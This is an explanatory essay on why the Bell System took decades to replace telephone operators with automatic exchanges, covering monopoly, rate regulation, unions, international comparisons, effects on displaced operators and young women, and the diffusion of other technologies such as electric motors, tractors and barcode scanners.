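Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, wonders whether AT&T would have automated faster if it had not been a monopoly. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow made the classic argument that a monopolist gains less from a cheaper method than a company in a competitive market would, because part of the new profit only replaces profit it was already earning. A company with rivals can also lose customers by waiting, but in most cities Bell's customers had no other telephone company to switch to, so Bell lost little more than the wages it could have saved.

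The dates do not fit well with the argument that monopoly slowed the change. Bell had 56% of the country's telephones in 1902 and 51% in 1907, when it faced the most competition and had almost no automatic exchanges. In 1913 AT&T reached a settlement with the Department of Justice that, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, effectively made it a regulated monopoly. Its engineers recommended the machines four years later. Bell's share rose from 66% in 1922 to 79% in 1932, the decade in which it converted fastest. The machine was also improving over these years, so the dates cannot prove that monopoly helped, but they do show that a decade or more of strong competition had not been enough to make Bell switch.

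Monopoly may even have made the machines more profitable, because it gave Bell more customers in each place. Suppose that converting a town costs $100,000 however many customers it has, and saves $15 per customer over the life of the equipment. A single company with 10,000 customers saves $150,000 and converts. Two companies with 5,000 customers each save only $75,000, so neither does. (The figures are invented.)

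Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of cement plants to support this argument. In *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021) examined every decision by an American cement plant to adopt a fuel-saving kiln between 1973 and 2013. Plants were more likely to adopt it when fuel was expensive, local demand was strong and few competitors were nearby. In an earlier version (2017), they also found that plants with more competitors responded less to potential fuel savings. Their explanation is that competition can leave each plant with too few sales to recover the cost of the kiln.

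Telephone exchanges differ from kilns in two ways that weaken the comparison. Much of the cost of an automatic exchange rose with the number of lines, so a company with half the customers could buy roughly half the selectors and connectors. Competition between local telephone networks also rarely lasted, because customers preferred the network that reached the most people, whereas two cement plants can share a region for decades.

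A good test of whether monopoly slowed the change would compare Bell's cutover dates in cities where it had a rival with those in similar cities where it had none. By the 1920s few rival networks were left, and the cities that still had one were probably unusual in other ways. Newspaper reports, the main source for the dates, often do not make clear which company was converting. A rival would also have competed with Bell for operators, which could have raised their pay and given Bell more reason to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross left the effect of local competition for further research.

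The comparison would still not show what a telephone industry without the Bell System would have looked like. Bell was large enough to pay for a long research programme and a manufacturer that made equipment to its own designs. Several smaller companies might have bought Strowger's switches earlier, or might not have been able to afford a machine that worked in New York.

### Regulation

State commissions set the prices of local telephone service, and federal regulators set those of calls between states. Both used rate-of-return regulation, which limits a company's profit to a set percentage of the capital it has invested. In its simplest form, the rule is

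R = E + D + sK

where R is the revenue the regulator allows in a year, E is operating expenses such as wages, D is depreciation (the yearly share of the cost of equipment as it wears out), K is the capital invested, and s is the permitted rate of return.

The company recovers its operators' wages through E but earns no profit on them. It does earn a profit on machinery, which is part of K. If s is higher than the return investors require, each extra dollar of capital brings extra profit. Economists call the resulting tendency to use too much capital the Averch–Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962.

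Suppose an exchange pays its operators $100,000 a year and could replace them with a $600,000 machine that lasts twenty years. Investors require a 6% return, and the regulator allows 8%. These figures are also invented, and they leave out the cost of the old switchboard.

| Yearly amount | Operators | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and maintenance | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Depreciation | 0 | $30,000 |
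| Return investors require (6%) | 0 | $36,000 |
| Full cost | $100,000 | $106,000 |
| Return the regulator allows (8%) | 0 | $48,000 |
| Revenue the regulator allows | $100,000 | $118,000 |
| Profit above what investors require | 0 | $12,000 |

The machine costs $6,000 a year more than the operators, but customers pay $18,000 more, so the company is $12,000 better off. The company gains this much only if the regulator approves the higher prices and few customers give up their telephones because of them.

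Regulation could also have weakened the incentive to save money, because a company keeps none of its savings if the regulator promptly passes them all on to customers. But then the company could increase its profit only by investing more or serving more customers, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that Bell needed automatic switching to grow. In the 2022 version of their study, they found that the number of residential telephones in medium-sized cities rose after a cutover, by more than 50% over ten years in the average city, and had not been growing unusually fast before. Some of that growth may have been a reason for the cutover rather than a result of it, since Bell installed machines where it expected to need more capacity.

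Bell could also choose where to recover the cost. Local and long-distance calls used the same exchanges, but different regulators set their prices. Milton Mueller's history of the industry, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, describes how AT&T assigned shared costs to the states, where regulation was stricter, to justify higher local rates. Newspapers often reported rate increases alongside cutovers, in one case "because of added expense of the dial system". These examples show that companies could charge customers for the machines, though Feigenbaum and Gross judge that the technology's effect on prices was modest overall.

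Regulation cannot have given Bell a very strong incentive to spend on capital. If it had, Bell would have wanted machines even where they saved little, and its engineers would not have recommended in 1917 that single-exchange cities keep their operators. Because any such incentive favored machines, regulation makes the late conversion of small towns slightly harder to explain.

Regulators could still have delayed the change by refusing to approve new prices, since some commissions already faced accusations that they allowed increases too easily. But companies sought approval while they were preparing to convert an exchange, so the approval process need not have added any time. Feigenbaum and Gross describe no case in which a commission stopped a conversion. Maine's commission allowed the change in Bryant Pond even though it expected service there to get worse.

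### The operators' unions

In 1897 Mary Honzik formed a union local for women operators in Cleveland, but it soon collapsed. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) attributes this to high turnover and anti-union pressure. Operators in Boston organised more successfully from 1912, led by Julia O'Connor, a former operator. By 1921 the union had more than 160 chapters for operators in 31 states, and operators across the country had held nearly a hundred strikes since 1900.

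Telephone operators' most successful strike began on 15 April 1919, when operators throughout New England walked out. The federal government had taken control of the telephone system during the First World War, and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, would neither negotiate with the operators nor let the companies do so. According to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*, a short history from Mass Humanities, strikebreakers could not keep the system working, and Burleson gave way within a week. The operators won higher pay, the right to organise, and changes to the split shifts that had divided their working day with a long unpaid break. In June, according to IBEW 1245's *The 1919 Telephone Strike*, a union local's account, telephone workers in California walked out after the union's leaders tried to call off a national strike.

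According to Mass Moments, the New England strike persuaded the company to depend less on operators. The strike may well have strengthened the case for machines, but it did not start the programme, because the Norfolk exchange opened only seven months later and must already have been in preparation.

Historians disagree about how hard the union fought the dial. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), an essay reviewing four books on the subject, follows Stephen Norwood's account. In that account, the union insisted that customers could not dial their own calls and, if it could not stop the machines, wanted shorter hours so that fewer operators would lose their jobs. According to the essay, the union went on strike over the dial in 1923. Venus Green, by contrast, criticises the unions for turning operators' resistance to new technology into demands for better pay and shorter hours.

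*Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923) supports Green on what the operators wanted. Simons wrote it from Boston for *The Worker*, a Communist weekly, when several thousand operators had been on strike for four weeks. They wanted a seven-hour day instead of eight hours, and $5 more a week. Operators reached the top rate of $22 only after more than five years. Simons mentioned automatic telephones only as a motive for the company, which he thought wanted to destroy the union before it could demand money for operators who had to train for other work. A Communist newspaper had good reason to emphasise a fight over machines if there was one. But a shorter day would also have spread the remaining work among more women, so the demand could have helped protect jobs from automation too.

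The company refused to negotiate and won. It set up a union that it controlled, which left operators without an independent organisation for much of the time Bell was converting its exchanges. According to the history blog Through the Hourglass, the union's leaders assured operators in the early 1920s that the companies would need them for at least another generation. Later telephone unions sought compensation or other jobs for displaced workers and otherwise accepted the machines, according to the 2007 essay.

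If unions had delayed conversion, cities where operators had organised should have converted later. In the 2022 version of their study, Feigenbaum and Gross recorded which cities had an operators' union or a strike by 1920.

| First cutover | Cities with an operators' union by 1920 | Cities with a strike by 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 17% | 7% |
| 1921–1925 | 26% | 10% |
| 1926–1930 | 19% | 9% |
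| 1931–1935 | 9% | 3% |
| 1936–1940 | 8% | 3% |
| None by April 1940 | 3% | 1% |

Larger cities had more unions and also converted earlier, so the table alone is weak evidence. When Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities in the same state and adjusted for population, a city with a union was still about 10 percentage points more likely to have had a cutover by 1940. The estimate for strikes was similar in size but could more easily be due to chance.

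Even the link between unions and earlier cutovers may partly reflect city size. The calculation assumes that each doubling of a city's population adds the same amount to its chance of a cutover, but the chance rose very steeply among the hundred largest cities. Well over half of the 143 cities with a union still had no dial service in 1940, so unions were not decisive. Feigenbaum and Gross left the test out of the main tables of their 2023 revision. The test is therefore weak evidence that unions hastened automation, but better evidence that they did not generally delay it.

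### Newspapers, customers and Congress

Newspapers regularly reported how many operators would lose their jobs in a cutover. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, this coverage led to government reports and then to congressional hearings in 1940, where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. The war stopped new installations soon afterwards, so any effect of the hearings would be hard to see, and there is no sign that they changed Bell's plans.

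Influential customers got exceptions. In 1924 the banker J. P. Morgan refused to use the dial system that the New York Telephone Company had brought to Wall Street, and the company laid a special line to give his office manual service. The rest of Wall Street still switched to dial. When dial telephones unexpectedly appeared in senators' offices in 1930, the Senate passed a resolution demanding manual ones.

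Companies usually announced cutover dates in advance. Feigenbaum and Gross found that some cutovers were late but that the delays were usually modest, and they do not give the reasons. Opposition could also have discouraged a company from planning a conversion at all, which reports of scheduled cutovers would not show.

### Britain, Australia and Switzerland

Feigenbaum and Gross compare the United States with Britain and Australia, where regulators differed and state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones.

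| Telephone system | First automatic exchange | Last manual exchange closed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | 1919 | 1978 | 59 |
| Britain | 1912 | 1976 | 64 |
| Australia | 1912 | 1991 | 79 |

The United States as a whole took more than ninety years, but Bell is the fairer comparison because it was a single organisation, like the British and Australian systems.

Switzerland finished earlier. Avenir Suisse, a think tank, says that the last manual exchange there, at Scuol in the canton of Grisons, closed in 1959. It gives no date for the first automatic exchange, so its account does not show how long the change took. Drawing on the memories of former employees, it attributes the delay partly to the quality of manual service. Operators found people whose numbers the caller did not have, checked the line and sometimes took messages. Avenir Suisse says that rising wages for women and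 fast-growing demand after the Second World War persuaded the state telephone company to automate completely. This explanation resembles Price's account of Bell's decision after the First World War, but it comes from one organisation's summary, which gives no figures on wages or costs.

The British and Australian dates are good evidence that the changeover could be slow without private ownership or American regulation. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of monopoly, because a single organisation dominated the telephone service in those countries too. A useful comparison would need a country where several companies competed for the same customers throughout the changeover.

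Countries may have taken similar lengths of time for different reasons. Australia's many small, remote settlements could explain why it finished late, while Britain is much more densely populated and still took 64 years. The two world wars also interrupted work in several countries at once. The year in which half of a country's telephones had dial service would be a better measure of speed, because the date of the last closure can depend on a single remote exchange.

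## How sudden was the change for the operators?

The Bell System took 59 years to convert its exchanges, but when a town changed to dial, its operators lost most of their work in one night. The national change was slow because towns converted at different times over several decades. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

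Cities of under 100,000 people typically converted all at once. Larger cities converted one neighbourhood at a time, so an operator there had some chance of moving to an exchange that was still manual.

The operators had warning, because companies spent two or three years preparing each exchange and newspapers announced the date. But an exchange needed extra operators while it prepared, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932), which studied twenty exchanges and companies that had changed or were changing to dial. After a full conversion, an exchange typically needed about a third as many operators as manual service would have required. Three of the exchanges passed most or all of their long-distance calls to another company, and there the reduction was 93 to 95%.

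### How Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on two groups: women who were already operators, and younger women who might have become operators if the jobs still existed. They used the same cutover dates, census returns and smaller cities as in their study of the industry's workforce.

For the younger women, they again compared converted cities with unconverted ones of similar size. Young women's employment had been changing at similar rates in both groups before the cutovers, which makes the comparison more credible.

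Following individual operators was harder. Researchers usually match people across censuses by name, birthplace and year of birth, but most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross relied instead on FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors:

1. They listed the women in these cities who were operators in the telephone industry, 96,183 in 1920 and 61,110 in 1930. The second list left out cities that had already converted.
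2. They found 34.6% of the first group and 37.0% of the second on the family tree.
3. About half of those women also had a link to the next census. This gave 16,253 operators followed from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 followed from 1930 to 1940.
4. For about three-quarters of the operators, they found comparison women who also had jobs, lived in the same neighbourhood of about 1,000 people, and were similar in age, race, birthplace and family situation. There were nearly five for each operator.

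The final sample includes only about one operator in six and probably overrepresents women whose descendants are interested in genealogy. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tended to miss. They also found that a woman's chance of being in the sample did not depend on whether her city had converted.

### The women who were already operators

Most operators left the job within ten years whether or not their city converted to machines, so the study had to separate the effect of the cutover from ordinary departures. In cities that did not convert, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than the comparison women to be telephone operators ten years later. In cities that converted, the gap was 8.7 points smaller, which means the cutover removed about a third of the operators who would otherwise have stayed.

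The table gives the effect of a cutover on operators' situation at the next census, in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ten years later | All ages | Aged 16–20 at first | Aged 21–25 at first | Aged 26 or over at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In another telephone industry job | +1.0 | +1.0 | (+0.5) | (+1.7) |
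| Operator in another industry | (+0.4) | (+0.3) | (+0.9) | (+0.8) |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | (−2.6) | −6.6 |
| In a different occupation or industry, if working | +10.9 | +12.1 | +9.9 | +12.5 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Women over 25 lost the most. For every 100 of them who lost an operator's job because of the cutover, roughly 50 to 60 were not working at the next census. A stricter comparison, between each operator and her matched neighbours, also shows employment falling for this group, but is inconclusive for the two younger ones. Operators in converted cities, especially older ones, were also somewhat more likely to move away.

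Displaced operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators in unconverted cities. This difference is estimated from typical earnings in each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross write that the displaced women's estimated pay fell by 5% while their counterparts' rose by 8%. Their coefficients imply a milder effect, with the displaced women's occupations still paying about 2% more than the comparison women's after losing most of an 8% advantage.

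These averages understate the effect on the women who were still operators when their city converted. A city could convert at any point in the ten years between censuses, and many operators in the sample had already left the job by then. The census also missed any unemployment that ended before the next count.

In 1933 Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, apparently had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

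According to *Telephone Operators*, a page on the engineering-history wiki ETHW, many operators went to run office switchboards and others left work to become wives or mothers. Linked census records give little evidence that the machines caused either change. Private switchboards employed about 41,000 operators by 1940, up from 23,000 in 1930, but displaced women were hardly more likely than other former operators to be among them. Younger operators did not marry or have children more often after a cutover, and there is only weak evidence that older ones married more often.

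Many people at the time thought marriage would solve the problem of operators losing their jobs. Feigenbaum's Broadstreet blog post *Adjusting to Automation* cites a 1925 Indianapolis Star story, headlined "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger", which reassured readers that 25 of the city's 250 operators would soon be married. That was only a tenth of them. Feigenbaum also found that few operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry, despite the companies' talk of retraining.

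### Turnover as a cushion

AT&T and the Bureau of Labor Statistics both estimated that as many as 40% of a company's operators resigned in a typical year. A company that stopped hiring could therefore shrink its operator workforce very quickly without dismissing anybody. If 40% left every year, 100 operators would become 60 after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three.

The Bureau's figures for one exchange, which changed to dial in 1927, show how this could work.

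| Year | Experienced operators | Trainees | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 | 288 | |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 | 279 | −3% |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 | 187 | −33% |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 | 157 | −16% |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 | 129 | −18% |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 | 124 | −4% |

The number of operators never fell by as much as 40% in a year, so ordinary resignations could have accounted for the whole decline. The Bureau does not say whether the company dismissed anyone. The machine took over local calls in 1927, but the operating staff took about two more years to reach its new size. The exchange's long-distance calls, all of which still needed operators, rose 54% between 1925 and 1930.

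Turnover protected operators less in a depression. Another exchange, with 591 operators, converted after the downturn of 1929. Resignations and vacancies at other exchanges could not absorb the surplus, probably because fewer women resigned when other jobs were scarce. The company kept many women on part-time.

High turnover also did little for women who had intended to stay. The 40% resignation rate averages new recruits, many of whom left within a year or two, with experienced women who had made a career of the job. By 1940, 40% of the operators in the telephone industry were married, up from 12% in 1920, and most were over 25. Feigenbaum and Gross found the largest losses among older women like these.

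Because of turnover, much of the loss fell on women who had not yet been hired. A company with 40% annual turnover had to recruit 40 women a year to keep 100 operators. If it needed only a third as many operators, it recruited about 13 a year, and the other 27 women had to find a different first job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white women born in the US around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940, although only about 4% of those with jobs were operators in 1920. Closing this entry route therefore affected several times as many women as held the job at any one time.

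### The women who came next

After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80% and stayed low. Young women's share of the remaining operators also fell sharply, which fits with companies keeping experienced staff and hiring few beginners.

Yet young women in the converted cities were about as likely to have a job as before. The share of women aged 16 to 25 who were working changed by 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9 points. The lost operators' jobs amounted to 0.66% of all women in this group, so the best estimate is that other work replaced all of them, but the data cannot quite rule out that it replaced none. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in employment in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35.

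The next table shows where the young women worked instead. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an occupation's share of working women in the age group. Brackets again mark results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Occupation | Aged 16–25 | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | (+0.49) | +0.55 |
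| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | (+0.12) | (+0.11) |
| Office machine operator | (+0.05) | (+0.03) | (+0.06) |
| Sales clerk | (+0.08) | (+0.18) | (−0.02) |
| Other office clerk | (−0.26) | (−0.21) | (−0.31) |

Typists and stenographers earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) found in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that after a cutover, working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about the same as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paid ones.

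### Why other jobs appeared

If the would-be operators had spread across existing occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06, but both gained much more. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for women the telephone company no longer hired. For example, a doctor who had never been able to compete with the company for staff might now hire a stenographer to write up patient notes.

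Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. The study found no such pattern in restaurant work, which grew more than secretarial work. So the evidence for new kinds of work covers only about a third of the lost operator jobs, and growth in familiar kinds of work may have replaced the rest.

Feigenbaum and Gross also considered several other explanations:

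- **Lower wages.** If employers hired the extra women only because they had become cheaper, wages should have fallen. There was no clear sign of this in the 1940 census, but the comparison used only 72 cutovers and could not exclude changes of up to 10% in either direction.
- **Pushing out other workers.** Young white women did not take a larger share of the jobs in the growing occupations, so they do not seem to have displaced anyone else.
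- **Savings from dial service.** The machines saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, too little to create many jobs.

Other work did not make up for the loss everywhere. Young women's employment held up less well in manufacturing cities, where most industrial jobs went to men and employers needed fewer young women for office work. In the cities the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after cutovers, with larger falls where the local slump was deeper.

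### How far the result carries over

Most operators were young, white, American-born women, and AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross caution that such women may have had more job options than other women. The operators were also looking for work while offices were expanding. The share of women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950. But employers barred women from many occupations, which could have made it easier or harder for the operators to adjust.

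The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that existing workers lose more than newcomers. A woman of 30 with ten years at the switchboard had skills that few other employers wanted, while a girl of 15 could still learn to type. Feigenbaum and Gross cite similar results from research on industrial robots, in which older displaced workers bore most of the losses.

The finding that employment recovered depends more on the circumstances. The study compared converted cities with unconverted ones, so it could measure only how a city adjusted while others still had manual exchanges. Some displaced operators moved to towns with those exchanges. Telephone operation also accounted for only about 2% of women's jobs nationally, and because the conversions took decades, few places lost those jobs at the same time.

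Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to be more gradual than a cutover, which would give young people time to choose other careers. If they are right, young people could adjust even more easily than the women of the 1920s did. But a technology that reached every city within a few years would remove two things that helped the operators: jobs in places that had not yet converted, and employers elsewhere who were still hiring.

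## Do other technologies show the same delay?

Many technologies took decades to spread, and once Bell began converting its exchanges, its pace was near the slow end of the usual range. Economists often measure this pace as the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri's study of American farm tractors, collects such measurements from earlier research.

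| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, in different parts of the US | 4 to 12 |
| A group of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Most of a group of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Bell's dial telephones | about 30 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |

The Bell figure is a rough estimate from the company's own numbers. The share of its telephones with dials rose from 21.7% at the end of 1928 to 32% in 1930. If the share had been growing along a logistic curve at the same rate before 1928, it passed 10% in about 1925. A curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures reaches 90% in the mid-1950s. Those thirty years include the Depression and the wartime halt, so Bell might otherwise have been close to the middle of the range.

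But this measure leaves out most of the ninety years. Bell didn't pass 10% until more than thirty years after the La Porte exchange opened, and it closed its last manual exchange more than twenty years after passing 90%.

Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways found faster adoption. On average, half of the large firms in an industry had adopted an innovation after 7.8 years, according to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020), a survey of this research. The fastest innovation took less than a year and the slowest took 15. Bell needed about 17 years to convert half its telephones. However, Mansfield counted firms, so Bell would have counted as an adopter in 1919, when nearly all its customers still spoke to an operator.

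### Thirty years for electricity and computers

In the interview with Rodriguez and colleagues, Michael Webb compared the telephone with two much larger technologies, electricity and information technology. He said the two each took 30 years to reach half of their adopters, counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers, and that their curves "sit exactly on top of each other". He named no source and wasn't sure why economists used those years.

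The dates and the chart he described match Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), *General Purpose Technologies*. They date a technology's arrival to the year it reaches 1% in the median industry. For electricity, they used its share of the power that drove machinery in 15 manufacturing industries, and estimated that the median passed 1% in 1894. For computers, they used the share of equipment and software in the capital of 62 industries, which gave 1971. The first date also fits the opening of the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, and the second fits Intel's invention of the microprocessor.

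Both technologies existed well before those dates. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. The table shows how much the length of the delay depends on the starting point. The years in which half of homes had electricity or a computer are calculated from Webb's figure of 30 years.

| Technology | Early working version | Later starting point | Half of users | Years from early version | Years from later start |
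|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in homes | 1882 | 1894 | about 1924 | 42 | 30 |
| Computers in homes | 1952 | 1971 | about 2001 | 49 | 30 |
| Bell's dial telephones | 1892 | 1919 | about 1936 | 44 | 17 |

The three took similar lengths of time, counted from an early working version. Bell looks fast in the last column partly because its count starts late, in 1919. Independent companies had put about 4% of the country's telephones on automatic service by 1910, so the national share must have passed 1% some years earlier. If the independents later converted about as fast as Bell, the national share also took around thirty years to rise from 1% to half.

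The matching curves in Jovanovic and Rousseau's chart are for households, although the starting dates come from industry. A family buying a computer is a poor model for a company replacing its workers, and Stokey leaves consumer goods out of her survey because different factors explain how they spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that information technology spread more slowly among businesses than electricity had.

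They were also puzzled that home computers had not spread much faster than electricity, because the price of computers relative to other goods fell by a factor of about 10,000 from 1960, while the price of electricity fell by a factor of about ten over the twentieth century. They suggested that electricity was held back because rural homes were hard to connect to the supply, and computers because people had to learn to use them. If so, the matching thirty years are closer to a coincidence than to a general rule.

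### Electric motors in factories

Electricity also took decades to replace steam in factories. Steam engines provided around 80% of factory power at the turn of the century (Devine, 1983), and electric motors provided less than 5% in 1900 (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). The motors' share passed 50% in about 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one.

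David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why electric motors were slow to change factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners kept this arrangement when they bought electric motors, and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else in the factory.

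The larger gains came from giving every machine its own electric motor. The building no longer had to support heavy shafts overhead, so it could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But getting these gains usually meant building a new factory, and it didn't pay to replace an old one that still worked.

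Manufacturing productivity followed the same pattern. Output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Using a motor only to turn the old shafts was similar to Bell's trial at Newark, where machines made the connections but customers still gave the number to an operator. In both cases the new equipment worked, but most of the savings depended on changing the system around it.

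David and Wright attribute only part of the delay to redesign, though. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. Labour also became more expensive when the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier.

### Tractors and wages

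Farmers could buy tractors from 1910 but bought few before 1920. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. One study that Manuelli and Seshadri cite concluded that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. A tractor saved labour, so its value depended on wages. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractor prices, adjusted for quality, had fallen steeply by the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards, so price alone can't explain why farmers waited.

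In one model of tractor adoption, farmers choose the cheapest combination of horses, tractors, labour and land each year. The model leaves out the usual explanations for delay, such as difficulty borrowing, uncertainty, and the cost of learning a new method. Using actual wages and prices, it still closely reproduces the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the slow start.

This is good evidence that a technology can spread slowly even when nobody makes a mistake and nothing needs reorganising. It does not rule out other difficulties for farmers, because a model with several adjustable parts can fit a single curve even if it leaves some of those difficulties out. Many tenant and small farmers may well have struggled to raise the money.

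Zhu Wang, the economist whom Price interviewed about the telephone, said that wartime wages also sped up the adoption of tractors. This makes Price's emphasis on wages more plausible, since labour costs also rose sharply just before Bell's first cutovers. But Bell had been preparing to automate for years before wages rose.

### Barcode scanners

Feigenbaum and Gross give barcode scanning as another example of a machine that replaced labour in one task but required many other changes. A scanner saved time at the checkout, but to get the full benefit, a shop also needed computers and stock-control software, staff and customers who understood the system, and suppliers who printed codes on their packages.

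The first barcode scanner went into service in 1974 at a supermarket in Troy, Ohio, according to the economists Basker and Simcoe. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, Basker (2012) used census records of individual shops from 1972, 1977 and 1982 and found that early scanners raised a shop's sales per worker by about 4.5% on average in the first few years. The gain was larger in shops that sold more packaged goods.

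Basker concluded that scanners spread slowly mainly because the early gains were small compared with the cost of installation, not because shops and suppliers failed to coordinate. This is evidence against the idea that the need for linked changes held scanners back. The two explanations are still related, because a scanner saved more when more products carried a barcode. A shop's poor return in 1977 may have been due to suppliers that had not yet added barcodes to their packaging.

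### Hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics

Some technologies spread much faster. Hybrid corn, bred by crossing selected lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, farmers adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions because it required no dramatic change in how they farmed.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains why farmers in some regions adopted hybrid corn much later than those in others. The breeding method existed by 1918, but breeders had to develop separate varieties for each area. Good varieties reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. Some parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948 to reach that share.

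Seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed. Farmers switched fastest on good land and large farms, where a percentage gain in yield was worth the most. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrid seed's share settled at 30 to 60%, because on poor land the extra yield didn't cover the cost of the seed. Bell converted its exchanges in much the same order. The main difference is that hybrid corn spread faster, probably in part because a farmer could test it on a small part of a field. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with it the first time. A telephone company with a single exchange could not try dial service on such a small scale.

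Even in this fast case, farmers waited more than ten years after the method appeared for a product they could use. Southern farmers waited nearly thirty years from 1918 for good seed, about as long as Bell's customers waited for a dial.

Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the middle of the twentieth century, and Feigenbaum and Gross note that neither required a significant change in medical practice. A doctor who already wrote prescriptions could prescribe a new drug. But how fast they seem to have spread again depends on the start date. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and manufacturers produced it in quantity only during the Second World War.

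### Point solutions and system solutions

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two ways of using a new technology. A point solution fits into an existing task without changes to the rest of the business. One of their examples is software that a bank uses to detect fraudulent card payments. A system solution is worthwhile only if a company redesigns the work around it. Their example is an online shop that predicts what customers want and sends the goods before they order, which would require new arrangements for returns, payment and stock.

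Hybrid seed and antibiotics required little change to the systems around them, and they spread quickly once a good product existed. Electric motors and automatic switching spread slowly, and most of their savings depended on redesigning the systems around them. Feigenbaum and Gross add two more examples of technologies that needed such redesign. Cranes could replace dockworkers only after shipping companies and ports had invested in containers and new ships. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also introduced a new taxpayer identification system and moved work from local branches to central offices.

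The distinction is useful but does not fit every case. Manuelli and Seshadri can explain with wages and prices alone why tractors took fifty years to spread, so a technology that mostly replaces one input with another can also spread slowly. Redesign does not always take decades. A government report on the first stages of the tax authority's changeover appeared in 1964, only twelve years after the election forecast that made computers famous.

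Whether a technology is a point or a system solution can also depend on how people use it. The electric motor was a point solution when it turned an old shaft, and became part of a system solution when it made a new kind of factory possible. The label is hard to apply in advance because people may not know a redesign is worthwhile until somebody has tried one.

Profit explains more of the cases than the need for redesign does. Farmers, shops and telephone companies all adopted sooner where the new method saved or earned more. The need for redesign can reduce that profit, as can low wages, small scale and a machine that still works poorly.

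### Bank tellers and elevator operators

Cash machines automated a bank teller's best-known task, but the number of tellers rose at first. Webb credits the explanation to the economist James Bessen. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones to more than make up for the smaller staff in each. Tellers spent less time handing out cash and more on other services.

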